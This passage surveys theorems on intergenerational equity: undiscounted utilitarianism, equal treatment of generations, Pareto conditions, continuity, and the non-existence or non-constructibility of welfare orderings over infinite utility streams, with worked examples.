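On the rising path, generation 1 saves about 71 per cent of its wealth for successors who will be richer. John Rawls shared Arrow's worry that undiscounted sums can require such sacrifices. Calculations by Mirrlees and Chakravarty suggested that the present generation might have to save about half of national income.

In *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, Asheim and Buchholz replied that the size of the sacrifice depends on the utility function. In one of their examples, two generations can have any consumption levels that satisfy c₁ + c₂/4 ≤ 2. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of consumption, with half weight on the second generation, gives c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4. Maximizing an undiscounted sum of logarithms gives the same plan, because the value of extra consumption falls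 faster under logarithmic utility as a generation gets richer.

Asheim and Buchholz proved a general version for linear technologies with falling prices, a standard growth model, and a class of economies with an exhaustible resource. In these settings, any efficient, non-decreasing path is the unique best path under an undiscounted sum of utilities, given a suitable utility function. For example, to make the path that gives everyone 1/2 the best one, one can use a utility function that rises up to 1/2 and is flat above it. Gains above 1/2 then cannot make up for a loss below it. They break ties by total consumption, so that strong Pareto still holds.

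This weakens the case for discounting as a way of protecting early generations. But if one may choose any utility function, maximising an undiscounted sum rules out nothing beyond what finite anonymity and strong Pareto already exclude, so someone has to defend a particular function on other grounds.

Discounting can be much harsher on later generations. In the economies with an exhaustible resource, any constant positive discount rate drives consumption towards zero in the long run, even when a constant positive level is feasible.

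### What the positive result leaves open

The Suppes–Sen principle leaves many paths unbeaten. In the economy whose stock doubles, society could give nothing to the first ten generations and 512 units to every generation after them. The principle does not reject this path, because it uses up the budget and never gives a generation less than the one before. The principle also does not rank this path against the one that gives every generation 1/2 unit.

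Asheim and colleagues accept that the filter is "rather coarse". They added no further axioms because they wanted principles that people with different moral views could share, and they saw no equally uncontroversial way to settle the remaining conflicts. They mention that one could choose among the unbeaten paths on other grounds, for example by maximising a discounted sum.

Leximin does select a best path, but like maximin it lacks Epstein's substitution property. It ranks (0.9, 1000, 1000, …) below (1, 1, 1, …), even though the first generation's loss is small and every later generation gains a lot. A ranking that allows such sacrifices may have no best path, as with the undiscounted sum of logarithms.

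Eventual productivity is an assumption about the world that can fail if returns on saving fade too quickly or if capital is a poor substitute for natural resources. Even when it holds, it does not guarantee sustainability on its own. For example, at prices 1, 2, 1/2, 1/4, …, the path (0.3, 0, 0.7, 0.7, …) costs exactly 1. No finite rearrangement is cheaper, because the path gives least where consumption costs most, so no feasible path ranks above it under the Suppes–Sen principle. Yet generation 1 behaves unsustainably, because it consumes 0.3 and leaves 0.7 units of wealth, enough to give its successors only about 0.23 each.

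### Adding a preference for equality

Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, call finite anonymity a *procedural* principle and contrast it with *consequentialist* principles, under which some changes to the distribution make a stream better. The best-known consequentialist example is the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, under which a stream becomes better if a better-off generation gives some of its well-being to a worse-off one, provided that the giver does not end up below the receiver. For example, (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, …).

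In *An axiomatic approach to intergenerational equity* (2003), Toyotaka Sakai studied how such principles combine with equal treatment, using a related condition that favours averaging a stream with a rearrangement of it. Some ordering satisfies a strong version of this condition together with anonymity and strong Pareto, but no ranking satisfies the basic version together with anonymity and sup continuity.

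In 2006 Sakai considered the Pigou–Dalton principle and asked whether restricting the set of paths could avoid the conflict. Sakai found that if a ranking satisfies anonymity, the Pigou–Dalton principle and further standard axioms such as continuity, its domain contains no sustainable consumption path. The domain also has an empty interior, which means that every path in it has paths outside the domain arbitrarily close to it.

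This does not contradict the positive result of Asheim and colleagues, who did not require continuity. Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007) report in *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* that two of Sakai's 2006 theorems need no Pareto condition, only the Pigou–Dalton principle, a one-sided form of sup continuity and the transitivity of strict preference.

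A simple example shows how equalising transfers conflict with continuity. Start with x = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and let generation 2 give 1/4 to generation 1. The result,

y = (1/4, 3/4, 0, 1, 0, 1, …),

is better than x by the Pigou–Dalton principle. Generation 1 can now share its gain with generation 3, which has nothing, while generation 4 makes up part of generation 2's loss. Both transfers go from a better-off generation to a worse-off one, and they give

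(1/8, 7/8, 1/8, 7/8, 0, 1, …),

which is better again. By continuing in this way, one can spread the original transfer over 25 pairs of generations, so that each of the 50 is only 0.01 away from its level in x. Every step is an improvement, yet the streams get arbitrarily close to x, where they started. By sup continuity, since y is better than x, it must also be better than streams close enough to x. But these streams came from y through a series of improvements.

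Leximin satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle and ranks all these streams as the transfers require, so it must violate sup continuity. Bossert and colleagues confirmed in 2007 that orderings can combine finite anonymity, strong Pareto and a preference for equalising transfers if they don't need a numerical representation. Anyone who shares their view that continuity is a technical requirement can therefore keep the preference for equality without restricting the domain.

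## Continuity and numerical welfare functions after Epstein, 1997 to 2026

Epstein set continuity aside, but other economists kept asking which versions of it are compatible with equal treatment. One candidate was continuity in the *Mackey topology*, which economists use to model markets with an infinite horizon. It measures how close two streams are by multiplying their difference in each period by a weight that tends to zero over time. A sequence of streams approaches a limit if the largest weighted difference from the limit tends to zero for every such list of weights. Differences in the remote future therefore count for little.

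As Andrade and colleagues explain, Brown and Lewis showed in 1981 that every ordering with this kind of continuity is *myopic*, meaning that if x is better than y, x stays better when y receives any fixed improvement that starts late enough.

In *Equity, continuity, and myopia* (1997), Shinotsuka proved that the only preference satisfying both Mackey continuity and equal treatment is the trivial one, which never ranks one stream above another. The theorem requires only that the preference be asymmetric, meaning that if x is better than y, then y is not better than x, so it also covers incomplete preferences.

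A short argument shows why, if equal treatment means that finite rearrangements never affect a strict preference. Suppose x is better than y. By continuity, this remains true if we replace all sufficiently late levels in both streams with 0. Say this leaves (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0, …) and (0.5, 0, 0, …). Also by continuity, we can add the second stream's 0.5 to the first at a late enough date, and then the first stream's 0.9 and 0.2 to the second, without changing the preference. So

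(0.9, 0.2, 0, …, 0, 0.5, 0, …) is better than (0.5, 0, …, 0, 0.9, 0.2, 0, …).

But these streams contain the same levels, so one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Equal treatment would then make the first stream better than itself, which is impossible.

Continuity in the product topology limits concern for the future even more. A discounted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives (1, 1, 1, …), (0, 2, 2, …) and (0, 0, 4, 4, …) the same score of 1, because the larger amounts make up for the delay. In the product topology, streams continuing this pattern approach (0, 0, 0, …), which scores 0, so the sum is not continuous there, although it is Mackey continuous. Andrade and colleagues proved in 2026 that every ordering continuous in the product topology is *eventually blind*, meaning that if x is better than y, late enough improvements to y never reverse the ranking, even if they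 grow with the delay. Among locally convex topologies, a standard class, the product topology is the finest for which every continuous ordering is eventually blind. If well-being always lies between 0 and 1, compensation for delay cannot grow without limit, and the product and Mackey topologies coincide.

Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024), in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*, start with a ranking and construct a topology in which it is continuous. This is possible for every ranking, including the fair and Paretian ones. But closeness then depends on the ranking itself, so the original motive for continuity no longer applies.

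### Weak Pareto does not rescue sup continuity

According to Estevan and colleagues, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in 2003 that sup continuity is incompatible with finite anonymity even when the Pareto condition is weakened to weak Pareto. Diamond's proof does not cover this case because it uses a gain to a single generation, to which weak Pareto does not apply.

One can prove this by adapting Diamond's argument. Let x list the rational numbers between 0 and 1, and form y by moving generation i's level a fraction 1/i of the way up to 1. Generation 1 moves all the way to 1, generation 2 moves halfway, and so on. Every generation gains, so y is better than x by weak Pareto.

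For any n, only the generations before the nth can gain 1/n or more. For each of them, we pick later generations whose levels in x form a ladder from its old level to its new one, with steps smaller than 1/n. We then rearrange y. The early generation gets the level of the first generation on the ladder, each generation on the ladder gets the level of the next, and the last gets the early generation's new level. If we use a separate ladder for each early generation, everyone ends up less than 2/n above their level in x. The rearranged streams are as good as y by finite anonymity, and they approach x as n grows, so sup continuity implies that y cannot be better than x.

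### No welfare function, even with two levels

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and instead required that a social welfare function represent the ranking. They proved that no such function satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if every generation's well-being is either 0 or 1.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … again list the rationals between 0 and 1. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let u(p) be the stream that gives generation n a 1 if rₙ is below p, and a 0 otherwise. Let v(p) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. If W is a social welfare function with both properties, then strong Pareto implies that W(v(p)) is greater than W(u(p)).

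Now take a larger number q. Infinitely many rationals lie between p and q, so infinitely many generations have 0 in u(p) and 1 in u(q), and none has the reverse. If the extra 1 in v(p) goes to a generation that has 0 in u(q), we swap it with the 0 of a generation whose rational lies between p and q. The result is equally as good as v(p), and u(q) Pareto-dominates it. If the extra 1 goes to a generation that already has 1 in u(q), then u(q) Pareto-dominates v(p) without a swap. In both cases, W(v(p)) is less than W(u(q)).

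For p = 0.3 and q = 0.45, the streams begin like this:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| u(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v(0.3) after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So each p has its own interval of welfare numbers, from W(u(p)) to W(v(p)), and no two of these intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so every p can be matched with a different rational. But the rationals can be put in a list, and the values of p cannot because there are uncountably many of them. This is a contradiction, so W cannot exist.

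For well-being levels between 0 and 1, Basu and Mitra's theorem implies Diamond's. If an ordering satisfies strong Pareto and sup continuity, then every stream is equally good as some constant stream, whose level can serve as the welfare number. If the ordering also satisfied finite anonymity, these numbers would form a welfare function satisfying both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, which Basu and Mitra proved impossible.

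Their theorem does not contradict Svensson's, because an ordering does not need a numerical representation. It only has to rank v(p) above u(p) and below u(q) whenever q is greater than p. A simpler example is the dictionary ordering of pairs of real numbers, which compares the first numbers and, if they are equal, the second. It ranks (p, 1) above (p, 0) for each p, so a numerical representation would again need a separate interval for each p, and the real line cannot hold that many. The dictionary ordering is still consistent. A planner also does not need a welfare function to find a best path, since leximin selects one in every economy with eventual productivity.

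### Orderings that nobody can write down

Svensson's orderings also depend on arbitrary choices. Fleurbaey and Michel (2003), in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, showed where such choices enter by constructing orderings from *ultrafilters*. A free ultrafilter declares some sets of whole numbers decisive. Exactly one of any set and its complement is decisive, the overlap of any two decisive sets is decisive, and no finite set is decisive. One stream then ranks at least as high as another if the dates at which its running total is at least as large form a decisive set.

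This gives a complete ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The running total of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is larger than that of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) at odd dates and equal to it at even dates. The first stream is therefore better if the odd dates are decisive, but the two are equally good if the even dates are. The two ethical conditions do not determine which set of dates should be decisive.

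Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe any ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. Zame confirmed this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) by proving that such orderings are not *measurable*. This means that if one draws two streams at random, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second is undefined.

The proof is simplest with two levels and strong Pareto. Suppose the ordering is measurable, and let coin tosses determine every level in x and y. Finite rearrangements do not affect which stream is better, so the event that x is better than y has probability 0 or 1 by a theorem of Hewitt and Savage. By symmetry, y is equally likely to be better than x. The two events cannot both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and x and y are almost surely equally good.

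Therefore, some stream z is exactly as good as almost every other stream. If we switch generation 1's level from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 in each stream, a random stream is still random, so almost every stream is as good as z both before and after the switch. But strong Pareto implies that one of the two versions is better than the other.

Zame concluded that one cannot prove that a fair and Paretian ordering exists from the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, even with a weaker axiom that permits an infinite sequence of choices and suffices for almost all of economics. He also concluded that, even with the full axiom of choice, one cannot prove that any particular formula defines such an ordering, although some formula might still define one.

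Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, the critic of discounting, proved that however all pairs of whole numbers are sorted into two classes, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in the same class. The corresponding claim can fail when infinite sets are sorted instead of pairs. A collection of infinite sets of whole numbers is *non-Ramsey* if every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Proving that such collections exist requires more than the weaker choice axiom.

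Lauwers derived a non-Ramsey collection of infinite sets from any ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and a Pareto condition for gains to infinitely many generations. An infinite set such as {1, 3, 6, 10, …} divides the generations into blocks: 1–2, 3–5, 6–9 and so on. The first stream gives 1 to the odd-numbered blocks and 0 to the rest, and the second does the reverse. The set belongs to the collection if the second stream is better. If a set belongs to the collection, dropping its first number makes the old second stream the new first stream, and the new second stream is no better than the old first one. The smaller set is therefore outside the collection. Lauwers handled the remaining cases by dropping other numbers.

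Lauwers recalls that Hermann Weyl compared a non-constructive proof to an announcement that a treasure exists, without revealing where it is, and adds that in this case nobody will ever reveal it. The independence proof that uses measurability assumes the existence of an infinity so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. Dubey and Laguzzi's 2023 result, about another kind of irregular set, does not need that assumption.

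### How many pairs such an ordering can rank

Zame also claimed that under any ranking with finite anonymity, almost all pairs of streams are tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) refuted this in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* by proving that some ordering satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto yet strictly ranks almost all pairs.

Their construction differs only slightly from Svensson's. They group all streams that are finite rearrangements of one another, rank the groups by the Suppes–Sen principle, and complete this ranking without adding any ties. Two streams are then equally good only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. A stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, and a random stream has probability 0 of matching any given one, so ties almost never occur.

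Zame showed that the set of pairs in which x is better contains no measurable set of positive probability, and neither does the set in which y is better. Zame concluded that the union of the two sets contains none either. This follows if the two sets are measurable, but it can fail if they are not, because the union of two such non-measurable sets can cover almost all pairs. Greinecker and Nielsen point out that the error does not affect Zame's other theorems, whose proofs apply this step only to measurable sets.

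So fair and Paretian orderings need not be indecisive. The added rankings are as arbitrary as before, however, so they do not make the orderings more useful. Zame's claim remains true of measurable rankings, which include familiar explicit rules such as the *overtaking criterion*, which compares undiscounted running totals. If coin tosses determine every level of well-being in two streams, each stream's total almost surely overtakes the other's infinitely often, and the criterion ranks neither stream above the other.

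### Which weaker Pareto conditions allow a welfare function

Basu and Mitra's theorem assumes strong Pareto. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, showed that the result still holds under a condition that does not require the welfare function to rise when only finitely many generations gain. Weaker conditions can allow a welfare function, depending on which levels of well-being are possible.

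In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) collected the earlier results and settled the case in which all but finitely many generations gain. Under each condition in the table, a stream is better if no generation loses and the generations described gain.

| Condition | Who gains | When a welfare function with finite anonymity exists |
|---|---|---|
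| Strong Pareto | at least one generation | never |
| Infinite Pareto | infinitely many | never |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | a share of the first n generations that exceeds some fixed positive fraction for infinitely many n | never |
| Lower asymptotic Pareto | a share that stays above some fixed positive fraction from some n on | only with finitely many levels |
| Asymptotic density-one Pareto | a share that tends to 1 | only with finitely many levels |
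| Almost weak Pareto | all but finitely many | only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Weak Pareto | everyone | only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |

"Never" applies only when there are at least two possible levels of well-being. With finitely many levels, the long-run average (more exactly, the lower limit of the average over the first n generations) satisfies lower asymptotic Pareto, because each gain is at least as large as the smallest step between levels. With infinitely many levels, gains can shrink towards zero and leave the average unchanged.

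A set of well-being levels contains a copy of the integers if some of its members form an increasing sequence that continues without end in both directions, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. The full range from 0 to 1 contains many such sequences. There is none in the set made up of the levels 0, 1/6, 1/4, …, which rise towards 1/2, and the levels 1, 5/6, 3/4, …, which fall towards 1/2.

If each level in the first sequence belongs to one generation and every generation then moves up a step, everyone is better off, but the new stream contains exactly the same levels as the old one. So a ranking that is also indifferent to *infinite* rearrangements violates weak Pareto here. Dubey and Mitra proved in 2011 that finite anonymity already rules out a welfare function, which is harder to show.

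Where the levels do allow it, Dubey and Mitra's function is a weighted average of a stream's greatest lower bound and least upper bound. It satisfies weak Pareto but gives (1, 4, 3, 3, 3, …) and (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) the same score, although all but two generations do better in the first. Dubey and Laguzzi avoid this by counting the generations at each level. If the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, they start at level 1 and stop at the first level that infinitely many generations have. They rank a stream higher if it has fewer generations at the first level where the counts differ. Both streams above have one generation at level 1, but the first has none at level 2 and the second has infinitely many, so the first is better.

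A list of benchmarks can turn this comparison into numbers. For any two streams of unequal rank, the list includes a benchmark that the higher-ranked stream matches or beats and the lower-ranked one does not. A stream scores 1/2 if it matches or beats the first benchmark, another 1/4 if it matches or beats the second, and so on. The benchmarks can all be listed because each depends on finitely many counts. In Basu and Mitra's proof, every p would need its own benchmark, and there are too many values of p to list.

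The function is also stationary, unlike Dubey and Mitra's, and its value stays the same even under infinite rearrangements. The drawback is that its value may not rise when only a few generations gain. For example, (1, 4, 2, 2, …) and (1, 3, 2, 2, …) get the same score.

If the well-being levels contain a copy of the integers, every ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto yields a non-Ramsey set, so no such ordering can be described explicitly. If they don't, an explicit welfare function satisfies both conditions. Such a function is therefore available on the view that well-being has only finitely many distinguishable degrees, but not on the view that it varies continuously.

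### How writers on infinite ethics use these theorems

*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Basu and Mitra's theorem the "Diamond-Basu-Mitra Impossibility Result" and concludes from it that the result counts against "any sort of utilitarianism". That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem rules out giving every stream a real number but still allows streams to be ranked by their sums of well-being. The overtaking criterion compares such sums and satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, though it leaves some pairs unranked. The ultrafilter method ranks those pairs too, but nobody can describe the resulting ranking.

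The post is more careful about equal treatment, where it distinguishes finite from infinite rearrangements. Moving everyone up a step shows that infinite anonymity is a much stronger requirement than finite anonymity. Infinite anonymity is also more appealing when the infinitely many people live at the same time and no order among them seems natural. The overtaking criterion depends on such an order, so its success with generations does not carry over directly to an infinite population spread through space.

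Much of the constructive work uses incomplete rankings or numbers other than the reals. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys overtaking, averaging and *hyperreal* criteria, the last of which use a number system that includes infinite and infinitely small quantities. Hyperreal values escape Basu and Mitra's theorem because they are not real numbers, but the usual construction of them needs a free ultrafilter. In 2004, Lauwers and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed first checking whether the differences between two streams have a convergent sum. Comparing only running totals ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), because the first stream's total is always ahead, although both streams add up to 1. The differences sum to 0, so the check removes this bias towards the earlier benefit.

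The importance of the gaps in explicit rankings is also easy to overstate. These rankings leave almost all pairs of random streams unranked, but such streams have the same long-run average, and it is not obvious that either should be better. A very different kind of pair arises when a policy lowers each of the first ten generations by 0.1 and raises every later generation from 0.5 to 0.6. The overtaking criterion ranks the policy above doing nothing, because the policy's running total of well-being moves ahead at generation 21 and stays ahead.
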